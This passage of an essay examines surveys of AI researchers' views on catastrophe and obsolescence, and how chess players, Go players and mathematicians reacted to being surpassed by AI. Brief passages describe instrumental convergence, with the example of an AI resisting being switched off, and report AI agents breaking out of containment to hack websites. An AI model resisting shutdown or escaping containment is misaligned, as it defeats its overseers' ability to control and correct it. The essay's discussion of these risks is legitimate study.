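A small 2025 survey, reported in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026), found more pessimism. It covered 76 academics and industry professionals in AI and 212 members of the public, mostly in Europe. About 46% of the professionals thought AI's present effect on society was negative, and 51% expected its future effect to be negative. Among the public, the figures were 83% and 77%.

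These figures do not establish that experts became more pessimistic after 2024. Loakman and Lin recruited through university mailing lists, social media and industry contacts, and encouraged participants to pass the survey on. Even a random sample of 76 would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Europeans may also have been less enthusiastic than Americans all along.

### Concern without alarm

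Many experts think their field should take the risk of catastrophe seriously, even though they don't expect one. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and received 111 responses (about 10%). About 77% agreed that technical researchers "should be concerned about catastrophic risks", but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both.

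That combination is reasonable. An aircraft engineer should be concerned about crashes, and may also think that nervous passengers exaggerate the risk. But it means that the 77% is not the share of experts who are frightened.

Field found that opinions formed two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool, and expected that future systems would have no goals of their own and that people could turn them off. Others saw it as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. The first group tended to know less about AI safety research. Among all respondents, 63% had either never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it. This is the idea that systems with very different goals would all find it useful to survive and gain resources.

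Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with this research, but the link is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Scepticism could also cause the unfamiliarity, since people who find a danger implausible have little reason to read about it.

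### Obsolescence is mostly missing

Surveys rarely separate human obsolescence from human extinction. The 2023 questions combined extinction with "severe disempowerment", so someone who expected humanity to live comfortably but without power could give the same answer as someone who expected everyone to die. Michie's old question about a takeover was more precise in this respect.

Researchers have more often asked whether AI will surpass people or make them unneeded. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For every occupation, the forecast did not reach 50% until 2116, even though an occupation is largely a collection of tasks. Pew found that 39% of experts expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the United States over 20 years, and 25% were highly concerned about job losses. These figures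 concern employment and cannot show how many experts fear being useless.

The idea that people might become unimportant hardly appears in these surveys. The closest evidence comes from a May 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers, reported in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025). If machines had experiences, humans might no longer be the only beings on Earth with such rich mental lives. Among researchers who estimated the chance of AI systems having experiences by a fixed date, the median was 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100. Some 46% agreed that AI systems with experiences would be more dangerous to humanity than those without, and 25% disagreed, but researchers could think AI dangerous without thinking it would make people unimportant. We can't tell from these surveys whether Hofstadter's humiliation is common among researchers or almost unique to him.

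### Can an argument change people's minds?

A good argument might make worry more common, if worry depends partly on what people have read and heard. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard University. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compared the answers of 89 people who completed a survey before and after the event. Their main question was the 2023 one about extinction or disempowerment. They told respondents to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

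The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which sounds more dramatic, but respondents chose from seven wide ranges and the middle person had simply moved up one. Most people, 54 of the 89, did not change their answer. The effect was greatest among those who knew least about the subject:

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
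|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The audience was far from typical, since these people had chosen to attend an evening talk on why AI might kill everyone, and 93% already agreed beforehand that reducing the risk should be a global priority. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left unpersuaded. There was no comparison group, the second survey immediately followed the event, and the speaker was one of the study's two authors. The study is good evidence that a talk can shift the views of interested newcomers for an evening, but it included only ten self-described experts, too few to support any conclusion about experts.

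Field's survey included a fairer test on experts, with an equally modest result. Each respondent read one of four texts, chosen at random: a warning by Stuart Russell, Bill Joy's essay, a vivid forecast by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or an ordinary news story about AI. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the increase was not statistically significant. Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 for each text, so the test could have missed a small or moderate effect. Experts may have heard the arguments already, or a few pages may be too little to change a view held for years.

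### How many are alarmed, hopeful or both?

| Survey | Mainly hopeful | Mixed | Mainly worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Donovan and colleagues (answers from 2024) | 54% expected more benefits than risks | About 33% thought them balanced | 9% expected more risks |
| McClain and colleagues (2024) | 47% more excited | About 38%, including a few who did not answer | 15% more concerned |

The two surveys used different questions and samples but produced similar results. About half the experts who responded were mainly hopeful, a third or slightly more had mixed views, and between a tenth and a sixth were mainly worried. The 2023 survey fits this pattern, since about a third of its respondents were optimists who saw a serious chance of catastrophe. The share who count as "alarmed" is between 41% and 51% if the word means giving extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance, but 3% if it means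 naming existential risk as one's greatest worry.

Non-response makes all of these figures uncertain. In the 2023 question about long-run outcomes, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad one. If none of the 85% who ignored the invitation shared that view, the true figure for everyone contacted would be about 6%, and if all of them did, it would be about 91%. Neither extreme is believable, but non-respondents could plausibly have been half as likely to hold the view, which would make the true figure about 22%. Comparing the citations and employers of respondents and non-respondents cannot rule this out, because two researchers with identical careers may differ in how much they worry, and the less worried one may ignore the invitation.

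## What happened to experts whose own field was overtaken?

Chess players, Go players and mathematicians have already experienced a smaller version of what the surveys asked AI researchers about. Computers overtook the best chess players around 2000 and the best Go players in 2016 and 2017, and in 2026 they solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. Each group lost its lead in one skill. Anyone who gave up could turn to the many others in which people were still ahead, but a superintelligence would leave fewer of those.

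### Chess

After losing to Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov hinted that a human player had secretly helped the machine in the second game, and he demanded a rematch, which IBM refused. A year later, in León, Spain, he and Veselin Topalov played a match in which each consulted a computer during the games, a format Kasparov called Advanced Chess. He was still the world's top-rated player when he retired from professional competition in 2005. After reviewing the Deep Blue games for his book *Deep Thinking* (2017), he said he had more respect for IBM's team and a lower opinion of his own play than before.

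Kasparov could carry on because a chess career never depended on beating computers. Organisers ban players from consulting them during games, sponsors pay for matches between people, and spectators care about the players' rivalries and mistakes. The website Chess.com passed 100 million registered accounts in December 2022 and 200 million in 2025, helped by the pandemic and a popular television drama about a chess prodigy. Many of those accounts are dormant, but chess has clearly not declined. Computer evaluations have also made games easier to watch by showing beginners who is winning.

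Kasparov's idea of a partnership between human and computer has held up less well. For some years a strong chess player with a computer could beat a computer alone, but the programs improved until the human partner had little or nothing to add.

### Go

The South Korean Go player Lee Sedol, one of the greatest of his generation, lost 4–1 to Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo in March 2016. He retired in November 2019, aged 36, and told the news agency Yonhap that even if he became number one, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". A long dispute with South Korea's Go association may have made it easier to leave, but he gave much the same reason in 2024, when he told *The New York Times* that he had no longer been able to enjoy the game. He said people used to be in awe of creativity and originality in Go, and much of that had disappeared. Lee could have kept his profession and his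 fans, so his complaint was not about employment.

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) found that professional Go players who kept playing made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. Minkyu Shin and three colleagues studied 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a strong Go program to estimate each player's chance of winning after the move they chose and after the move the program would have chosen. They counted a decision as better when the player gave up less of that chance. If the two figures were 49% and 52%, for example, the player had given up three percentage points.

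Shin and colleagues also counted novel decisions, moves that did not appear in the records of earlier games. These became more common after AlphaGo and became associated with better play. Professionals had apparently been following some conventions that were wrong. For example, teachers used to discourage players from invading a corner early in the game, but professionals now do it routinely.

The study cannot show how creative the players had become. Free programs as strong as AlphaGo were soon available, and professionals presumably copied some of their new moves from them. The study counts a copied move as novel if no human had played it before, so its finding that novelty increased doesn't contradict Lee's regret about lost originality.

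### How the mood changed in mathematics

Mathematicians had far less time to adjust. In *Early-stage mathematicians in the age of AI* (March 2026), a doctoral student advised others at the same stage not to worry too much, but warned that the advice might be outdated for anyone reading after that month. In May, when an OpenAI model refuted Erdős's unit distance conjecture, graduate students at the University of Texas at Austin brought the news to Scott Aaronson's office. They were "morose", Aaronson wrote, and wondered whether everything might soon be over for young scientists like them, a question he could not answer.

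Some young researchers enjoyed the new tools. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student at Brandeis University who still used AI as an assistant, said he used to face a 500-page textbook without knowing whether any of it applied to his problem. AI could now point him to the parts he needed, and he felt "more focused, more motivated" while reading them, according to *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*.

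Terence Tao, probably the best-known living mathematician, spoke at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia on 24 July, days after an AI had refuted the Jacobian conjecture. He described "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices" and said that mathematicians needed to ask why they do mathematics. Howlett (2026), in *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse*, describes the lecture as unusually grave and Tao as not given to drama. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Howlett that mathematicians' experience might be an early warning for many other professions.

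On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. Two days later about 150 students, postdocs and professors gathered in a classroom at the University of California, Berkeley, to hear Ken Ono, a mathematician who had left academia for the AI start-up Axiom Math. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) reports that he told them they might be graduating into a profession that no longer existed. "You need to brace," he said. The audience was angry and interrupted every slide with questions. They may have been as annoyed that Ono worked for the kind of company causing the upheaval as they were by his warning.

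The next day Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but objected that companies were using famous problems as a benchmark when solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. More than 7,200 mathematicians signed within days, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026).

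In *Speeding Up the Process of Mourning* (2026), Omer Reingold, a theoretical computer scientist at Stanford, wrote that his colleagues had got past denial and were now in "some combination of anger, bargaining, and depression". He also felt awe and excitement. He thought junior researchers had every right to take their time, but told senior ones, including himself, to snap out of it. He thought bargaining was especially harmful, because people who hope a few new publication rules will save the old way of working do not prepare for its end.

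### Two days in October

The most detailed record of how mathematicians felt is *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of gut reactions to the 372 results OpenAI released on 6 October. The blog Proofs and Prompts asked for the reactions and published them with each writer's name but no job title. Xiaolei Wu, a group theorist, was on holiday in China when he began receiving messages with the same file attached. Almost all the major open problems in his field were on the list. He had expected this, but perhaps a year later, and he wrote that the rest of the day "felt long."

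The mathematician Roman Sauer's favourite trick replaces one kind of geometrical object with another from a distant branch of mathematics. He found it, along with two papers that used it, in OpenAI's solutions to two completely different problems. The creativity of the solutions stunned him. He concluded that mathematicians should not retreat to whatever they currently regard as uniquely human, because their role would then keep shrinking.

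Nicholas Williams insisted that, besides solving problems, mathematicians decide which conjectures are good. Still, he felt that the era when the ability to solve problems set mathematicians apart had ended, and said this was sad for those who like solving them. Henry Bradford felt disoriented and worried most about the next generation. It takes years of effort before anyone can contribute to mathematics, and he feared that bright young people would no longer have enough reason to put in those years.

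Henry Wilton was furious with OpenAI. He called open problems a resource because they give a field long-term goals and a way to measure progress. Mathematicians had built up this resource over decades or centuries, and OpenAI had used up a large number of the problems at once. It had not said who wrote its papers or how often its attempts failed, and its models had learned to reason from work that mathematicians had shared for free.

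These writers volunteered their comments within days of a shock, so the comments show the range of feelings better than how common each one was. Not everyone thought the anger was fair. When a group called the Association for Human Mathematics complained that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done," Aaronson imagined the English mathematician G. H. Hardy saying the same to Srinivasa Ramanujan, the self-taught Indian mathematician who sent Hardy pages of astonishing formulas.

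### Scott Aaronson's year

Aaronson's blog records his reactions to AI through most of 2026, and by September he no longer sounded detached. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026), he summed up his position on AI as a written scream, three lines of the letter A. He expected to prove any future theorems for enjoyment or edification, not because anyone needed him to. His 13-year-old daughter joked that if she wanted to become a mathematician, she had about two weeks left. Aaronson felt dread about his children's future when he put them to bed, and he no longer knew what to tell his graduate students about careers.

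The October release affected Aaronson's family more directly. OpenAI's model had proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards proving for as long as he had known her. Aaronson reports that their nine-year-old son taunted her that she had "got *cooked*". Moshkovitz complained about the paper, but she also imagined a possible future that would be "heavenly" for mathematicians with vision and creative ideas, because AI could help them check those ideas and carry them out.

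When an AI proved a conjecture of Aaronson's in November, he joked that his prediction had been right, so people should listen to him more. Someone who has spent years looking for a proof has more to lose than a proposer who wants to know the answer and can be pleased whoever finds it.

On 24 November, the day after Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs of another central conjecture about the limits of computation, Aaronson posted *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). He does not usually like alcohol much. He wrote that he would not call the drinking sad, just "*thirsty*", and that he prayed the "terrifying rollercoaster" would end in a world that he and his children would be glad to live in. Aaronson already has a professorship and a reputation, and he writes much less about his own employment than about whether anyone needs his work and what will become of younger people.

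### The MIT survey

Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, three graduate students in MIT's mathematics department, surveyed other early-career researchers about how they felt and published *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026) on 29 October. DeepTech reports that they had planned a small questionnaire as the basis for a letter to their department, but people passed it on until 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions had answered anonymously. Almost all answered before 6 October, so the figures don't capture the effect of OpenAI's 372 results or the Riemann proof.

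The main question was whether "the probability of you continuing in academic math" after their PhD or postdoc had increased or decreased "over the last couple of months". Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, quotes that wording and gives the answers to several other questions:

| Subject | More negative answer | More positive answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics | 70% said it had fallen | 9% said it had risen |
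| Motivation to do research | 77% felt less | 10% felt more |
| Getting a tenure-track job | 76% expected it to be harder | 7% expected it to be easier |
| Using AI for research | 55% disliked it | 31% liked it |

The main question recorded the direction of the change but not its size. A drop in someone's chance of staying from 90% to 85% counted the same as a drop from near certainty to almost zero. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) gives figures closer to actual decisions. It reports that 81% had considered changing their plans because of AI, but only 8% had decided to, while 56% were undecided.

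The sample was also far from random. Most respondents were in the United States, all had volunteered, and a questionnaire passed among worried friends will over-represent worried people. The response rate is unknown. Even so, the answers were so one-sided that the selection bias would have to be very strong for the typical young mathematician to be optimistic.

Many respondents used AI tools they did not like. DeepTech reports that more than 60% paid for an AI subscription themselves, and about 17% spent $200 a month from a modest stipend on the most expensive version of ChatGPT, largely because they feared falling behind. Some had stopped discussing unfinished work. One group showed a visitor a problem they had been struggling with for months, and they all agreed to work on it without AI. A few days later he emailed them a complete AI-generated proof. Other students said that their supervisors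 told them to ask the AI when they had questions, or sent them AI-generated proofs to check.

### Is understanding the real product?

Several mathematicians have replied that machines are taking over only the visible part of the work. Before the upheaval of 2026, David Bessis had argued in *Mathematica* that written proofs matter less than the slow change in how a person sees the objects the proofs describe. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto similarly treats understanding as the real product of mathematics. On this view, people still have to turn 17 million lines of verified code that nobody can follow into understanding. Tristan Buckmaster, who worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, put it more strongly at an MIT panel on 16 November: "For math to be important, it has to have human understanding" (quoted in Chu (2026), *Following the “mathocalypse,” mathematicians consider the future*).

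If that is right, mathematicians could specialise in "proof digestion", turning machine proofs into surveys, concepts and textbooks. In the MIT survey, more than half of the young researchers asked about this future said they would rather leave than do only that. Their answer is puzzling at first, because their most common reasons for choosing mathematics were understanding a subject deeply and creating or appreciating beauty, with solving problems third.

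One respondent compared a machine proof to a bridge between two mountain tops. Every plank is sound and anyone can walk across, but a person who has never climbed through the valley won't know why the bridge has to be there. For these students, understanding comes from the search. Someone who only studies the results may understand them less well and will certainly enjoy the process less.

The more serious objection is that AI will explain proofs too, as it has already begun to do with the Unique Games and Riemann proofs. Human explainers may last longer in teaching, but an employer who pays mathematicians for good explanations will eventually compare their explanations with a machine's, as employers can already do with proofs.

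A defender of human understanding can answer that having an explanation is different from understanding it. Even if a machine writes the best algebra textbook in the world, a student still has to read it to learn from it.

 

The same holds for every other reader, so only human understanding is safe from replacement by definition. A society pays for new theorems because everyone can use them, but it may not pay for one person's understanding, which mainly benefits that person and their students.

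In *Navigating the AI crisis* (2026), Tarik Aougab of Haverford College tries to close this gap by arguing that mathematics is by definition a human practice. If the only goal were to produce truths, he points out, society should divide its mathematics budget among people, computer models and planks of wood according to how many truths each could produce. That is a fair reason to reject output as the only goal. But the definition will not persuade a finance minister, who can agree that only people do mathematics and still ask how many mathematicians the country needs.

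### Choosing what matters

Mark Braverman, a computer scientist at Princeton, offers a different reply in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026), which Aaronson published on his blog on 4 December. He thinks researchers talk too much about what will happen to mathematics and should ask what they want to happen. Proving a hard theorem used to be enough, in most cases, to show that the work was important. Now that machines can prove such theorems easily, mathematicians have to decide openly which questions deserve attention.

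Outsiders may call this moving the goalposts. Braverman agrees, and says that doing so is part of the job. Most theorems have no direct practical use, so their significance comes from the value people give them. He writes that if someone discovered how to make gold, nobody would accuse appraisers of cheating for cutting its price the same day. AI can help people explore and evaluate questions, but it cannot decide what matters to them.

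The gold example also shows the limits of his reply, because the gold miners would lose their jobs even though the appraisers would be right. Mathematicians can decide to admire a good question more than a hard proof, but universities and governments decide how many mathematicians to pay. Machines can also influence experts' taste. Go players still choose their own moves, but programs have changed which openings players consider good.

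Braverman puts the academic research community in mathematics in the United States at about 8,000 people, a very small expense for a rich country. He adds that a society in which machines do most of the thinking will need many people who are good enough at mathematics to check and govern them. This second point is his best argument for continued funding because it gives people outside mathematics a reason to care, but it supports training people in mathematics more clearly than paying them to do pure research.

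Other proposals would change what the profession rewards. *Mathematics of the Future* (2026), by the MIT mathematicians Etingof and Gerovitch, proposes ending an "ownership culture" based on who proved what first. Hiring committees would rely more on talks, discussion, oral examinations and mentoring, which reveal what a candidate understands, and less on papers, which an AI may have written. Moritz Kaßmann, a German mathematician, told the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* that being first to prove a result was still the central test for appointments and promotions as late as August. He too wants more credit for clear explanation and for opening new directions. Departments could adopt such reforms quickly. The reforms would make competition for jobs fairer but would not create more jobs.

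### Why mathematicians cannot simply copy chess players

When a machine solves an open problem in mathematics, nobody else can be the first to solve it. A student could still prove the result by hand, but mathematicians have long needed new results to publish and get hired. Chess is different because people can still play each other after a program wins, even from the same opening, without knowing who will win.

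Chess organisers can also separate people from machines, because they can search players for hidden devices and a game lasts only a few hours. Research is harder to monitor, as the group that trusted its visitor discovered, because a project lasts months or years and takes place mostly in private. Some mathematicians now call themselves "AI vegans" and work without AI tools, but they cannot stop others from reaching their results first.

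Audiences matter too. Millions of people enjoy watching grandmasters under pressure, but hardly anyone follows research mathematics, so mathematicians cannot expect fans to pay their wages. In *What's not new* (Shalit, 2026), Orr Shalit of the Technion says he had his own existential crisis decades ago, when he noticed that only a handful of colleagues care about a typical pure mathematician's work. He finds some comfort in this, because mathematicians who learned to live with that indifference may already have the experience they need to cope with AI.

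Mathematicians have one protection that chess players lack, because universities need people to teach calculus. Teaching could support many of them for years, and the best might organise contests or restricted journals for unaided human work. But it would be easier to preserve mathematics this way as a skill and a pastime than as a research career for thousands of people.

### Jobs, status and meaning

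András Juhász of Oxford admits he fears for his job, but complains in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that mathematicians often confuse such fears with arguments about the purpose of research. He is right that the two should be kept separate, because different remedies would help with each.

Much of the distress in the MIT survey is about jobs. One respondent suggested that a university manager might see a choice between paying $40,000 a year for a postdoc and buying $2,000 worth of AI for a professor. Money would help, but the amounts on offer are small. In October, the Simons Foundation, OpenAI and Anthropic announced a $15 million programme, which one critic calculated would pay for only a few dozen two-year postdocs, even if all of it went to them. Career stage makes a large difference. Matt Baker, an established mathematician, wrote in *Some late-night thoughts on AI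 and the future of research in mathematics* (2026) that at this point in his career AI is "a fantastic tool".

Losing status hurts people whose reputation rests on doing what others cannot. Aaronson wrote that machines had "forevermore dethroned" human mathematicians as the main provers of theorems, and his son's taunt was about losing. Isabelle Gallagher, head of the French Mathematical Society, thinks her profession made itself vulnerable. In *Slow Maths* (2026), she criticises colleagues for turning technical virtuosos into heroes, giving ever larger prizes to a few people and racing to publish. She compares AI to doping in sport. Mathematicians would have less status to lose if their profession put less weight on being first.

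About 76% of those who answered said they would be unhappy if an AI solved a problem they had worked on, but their reasons may differ. An established professor might mind losing the credit, while a student might also lose a thesis chapter and the job that depended on it. Wilton, by contrast, is angry that a company has the power to damage the institutions of his field without asking anyone in it.

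Distress about meaning is the hardest to relieve. Job security might have reassured the graduate students who came to Aaronson's office in May, but the students who refused to spend their lives digesting proofs would presumably refuse even on a good salary. Williams will miss solving problems. Lee Sedol could have kept playing professionally but stopped because he no longer enjoyed it.

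## Do feelings distort what experts believe about AI?

Someone who hates the idea of machines surpassing humans may find it harder to believe that they will. Turing suspected this in 1950, when machines had overtaken people at little except calculation. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* lists objections to thinking machines, including one Turing called "heads in the sand", which holds that the consequences would be too dreadful, so people should hope and believe that machines cannot think. He wrote that few people put it so openly, but that it "affects most of us who think about it at all". In his view, people like to believe that humans are superior to the rest of creation, and preferably that they must be, because then nothing could take away their commanding position.

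Turing guessed that intellectuals were the most strongly drawn to the hope that machines cannot think, since they value thinking more than other people do and tend to base their belief in human superiority on it. He did not think this objection was substantial enough to need refuting. "Consolation would be more appropriate," he wrote, and suggested looking for it in the transmigration of souls.

Turing gave no evidence for his guess, and elsewhere in the paper he explained disbelief differently, saying that people have seen thousands of machines, most of them ugly and good for only one narrow purpose, and conclude that all machines must be like that. Anyone could make this mistake without having any feelings about machines. Psychologists use the term "motivated reasoning" for what Turing described under "heads in the sand", which is reaching a conclusion because one wants it to be true and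 then finding reasons for it. To detect it, they have to rule out ordinary mistakes, usually by changing something that affects people's feelings but not the evidence in front of them.

### What people value after reading about AI

The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin noticed how defensive people became when they discussed AlphaGo's victories. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes the experiments that followed at Stanford. Santoro and Monin listed 20 human attributes, including ten abilities that AI shares, such as using logic and remembering things, and ten that seemed distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour and feeling love. Half of about 800 members of the public then read an article about the AI revolution, and the other half read one about trees. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctively human attributes as more essential to being human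 than those who had read about trees did.

Simply telling people that AI was improving had the same effect. Contrary to Santoro and Monin's expectation, participants did not rate logic or language as less essential. Santoro and Monin ran the studies shortly before ChatGPT became popular, and they wonder whether people who now use such tools routinely still feel threatened.

The result fits the first half of Turing's conjecture, that people want to differ from machines in some important way, but it is poor evidence that feelings distort beliefs. The participants changed their view of what matters about people, and nothing suggests that they came to believe anything false about what AI can do. An article about AI may also remind readers of what machines lack without making them feel threatened.

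### The same work with a different label

Other psychologists show people identical work and change only what they say about who made it. In *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity*, 119 people each rated 28 images, half randomly labelled as AI-made and half as human-made. Participants rated images with the AI label lower, by about half a standard deviation (*d* = 0.51). The label had the largest effect on how expensive an image seemed, but this may not be prejudice, since AI images are cheap to produce.

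Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, chose a task in which the author should not matter. They took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that tells one trivial story in 99 ways, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. Then 556 people and 13 AI models chose which passage better matched a given style, such as Cockney or a sonnet. Some judges saw no labels, some saw correct ones, and some saw the labels swapped:

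| Labels | People who chose the AI passage | AI models' choices of the AI passage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

People were 13.7 percentage points more likely to choose an AI passage when they thought Queneau had written it. The effect is fairly small (*h* = 0.28), and some people may have been deferring to a famous author. Haverals and Martin tried more neutral labels, but only on the AI models, which remained biased.

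The models' bias against AI writing was two and a half times as large as people's, and a wish to defend human dignity presumably doesn't explain it. Haverals and Martin think the models learned the bias from human culture during training. If so, people could learn it from culture too, and a reader may mark down AI writing out of habit, without feeling threatened by it.

*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans) reports the largest set of experiments, 16 studies of creative writing with 27,491 participants. People rated writing lower when they believed that an AI had written it or helped to write it, mainly because it seemed less authentic, and the researchers' attempts to reduce this penalty had little effect. In *When AI Does the Work*, Milanova and Wang (2026) showed public health slogans to representative samples of 1,511 Americans and 2,117 Dutch people.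 Participants who thought an AI had written the slogans found evaluating them less meaningful.

Not every experiment finds that people rate work lower when it is labelled as AI-written. In *Know Your Author* (2026), Todasco and Cesare gave 254 people a story of about 200 words, and the label made no difference to their average ratings. With only about 85 people per condition, the study could have missed a small effect. In an experiment on relationship advice, reported in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), participants preferred AI-written advice however it was labelled. People may care less about the author when they want practical help.

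One result links the penalty more directly to human pride. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) cites an experiment in which art seemed less creative and less awe-inspiring when it was labeled as AI-made, especially to people who think that creativity is uniquely human. Turing would have predicted this, because those people have the most to lose if a machine is creative. But they may instead have given low ratings because they sincerely thought that machines cannot create.

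Chen and colleagues studied how people judge pictures that aren't labelled as human-made or AI-made. In late 2024, 11,123 readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten guessed whether a human had made each of 50 pictures, then named their favourite. Readers who chose a picture as their favourite were 22 percentage points more likely than other readers to judge it human-made. Among the readers most hostile to AI art, 47% of favourites were AI-made, but these readers usually believed that a human had made them. Someone who credits good AI art to people can go on thinking that machines make bad art. Again, wounded pride is only one explanation. A viewer may calmly reason that a picture this moving must have come from someone with feelings.

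Aaronson describes a prank in which an X user called SHL0MS posted a real Monet, said it was an AI-generated imitation, and asked people to explain why it was worse than a real one. Art lovers complained at length that it was flat, emotionless and lacking in depth. The AI label probably influenced their judgment, but the story is an anecdote. SHL0MS asked only for faults, people who saw none had no reason to reply, and nobody showed a comparison group the same painting with the correct label.

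### Are experts more biased than other people?

All of these experiments studied the public, so none tests Turing's claim about intellectuals. The best test of it is *Do as AI say*, in which physicians looked at chest X-rays, each with a piece of diagnostic advice. Human experts wrote all the advice, but some of it was labelled as coming from an AI. Radiologists, who specialise in reading such images, rated the advice lower when it had the AI label, but physicians with less expertise in the task did not.

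As Turing predicted, the people with the most valuable skill, here the radiologists, resisted the machine most. They had also been hearing for years that AI would replace them. But they know more than other doctors about how image-reading software fails, so they may have had better reasons to distrust it. Their distrust did not protect them, since physicians made worse diagnoses after bad advice however it was labeled.

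A follow-up with the same materials, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, did not confirm this result. It gave radiologists and other physicians only correct advice, and the label barely affected their ratings. The first experiment had included some wrong advice, and people forgive a machine's errors less readily than a person's, so the radiologists in it may have been reacting partly to mistakes and not only to a threat to their profession.

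Machine-learning experts seem to react in the opposite way to the first group of radiologists. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), readers trusted the abstract of a research paper more if they knew a language model had helped to write it. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) describes what appears to be the same experiment and identifies the readers as machine-learning experts. They also value thinking, but they work on AI and may be proud of it. Turing's conjecture is therefore too broad. People's resistance may depend less on whether they are intellectuals than on whether the machine threatens their own skill or demonstrates it.

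### Moving the goalposts

After Aaronson wrote about the refutation of Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026, many commenters tried to minimise it. Some said that Erdős's problems had never been serious mathematics. By September, Aaronson was complaining of a "neverending shell game", in which people say that of course AI can do the latest thing, but they will reconsider when it does the next one.

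People can also change their standards because they have learned something, as Hofstadter did when he lowered his opinion of chess after Deep Blue's victory. A fairer test is whether someone said in advance what would change their mind, and then changed it when it happened. Aaronson recalls that twenty years ago he and his most sceptical colleagues would have named two signs that it was time to panic: AI agents breaking out of containment to hack websites, and AI solving one of the Millennium Prize problems. Both had happened by September 2026, and he changed his mind.

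### Is fear the real bias?

Some critics think fear misleads the experts who are frightened of AI. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that people who fear superintelligence confuse intelligence with a desire for power. In his view, intelligence is the ability to find ways of reaching a goal, and the goal has to come from elsewhere. Humans often want to dominate because they evolved by competing, but engineers need not give machines that desire. Pinker compares the fear to worrying that jet planes, because they fly better than eagles, will swoop down and carry off cattle.

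Some people do imagine machines as angry or ambitious humans, but the main argument for danger relies on instrumental convergence. A machine whose only goal was to cure a disease could resist being switched off without any love of power. Pinker also wrote before there were chatbots trained on vast amounts of human text, and these might pick up human motives, good or bad. Kestin and Soares mention the good motives as a possible reason why the few experts who changed their minds at the Harvard event became less worried.

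Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer and essayist, compared belief in superintelligence to religion in a 2016 talk, *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*. He said believers expect a godlike being that will bring either paradise or the end of the world, and can feel important because they are among the few who have understood in time. A commenter on a forum for effective altruists, who try to use evidence and reason to do the most good they can, similarly argued that AI safety experts have a motive to believe they are right, because if they are, they may be some of the most important people in history.

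Aaronson agrees that AI doom sounds like an apocalyptic religion and that Yudkowsky comes across as a messianic prophet. But he says nobody has to take the prophecy on faith any more, because the evidence is front-page news. He likens this to being asked to accept Jesus after he has returned on a gleaming cloud. This is a good reply to anyone who still doubts that AI is powerful, but a weaker defence of the prediction that AI will destroy or displace humanity, since a machine can solve the Navier–Stokes problem and remain under control.

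Another suspicion is that warnings about AI serve commercial interests. *The AI Con* (2025), by the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, treats talk of doom as a form of hype because it makes AI products seem impressive. Companies do benefit from seeming powerful, but they also benefit from seeming safe, especially when governments are considering regulation, so they don't consistently gain from spreading fear. Commercial interest also cannot explain why Hinton left Google before giving his warnings.

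### Eighty hours of argument

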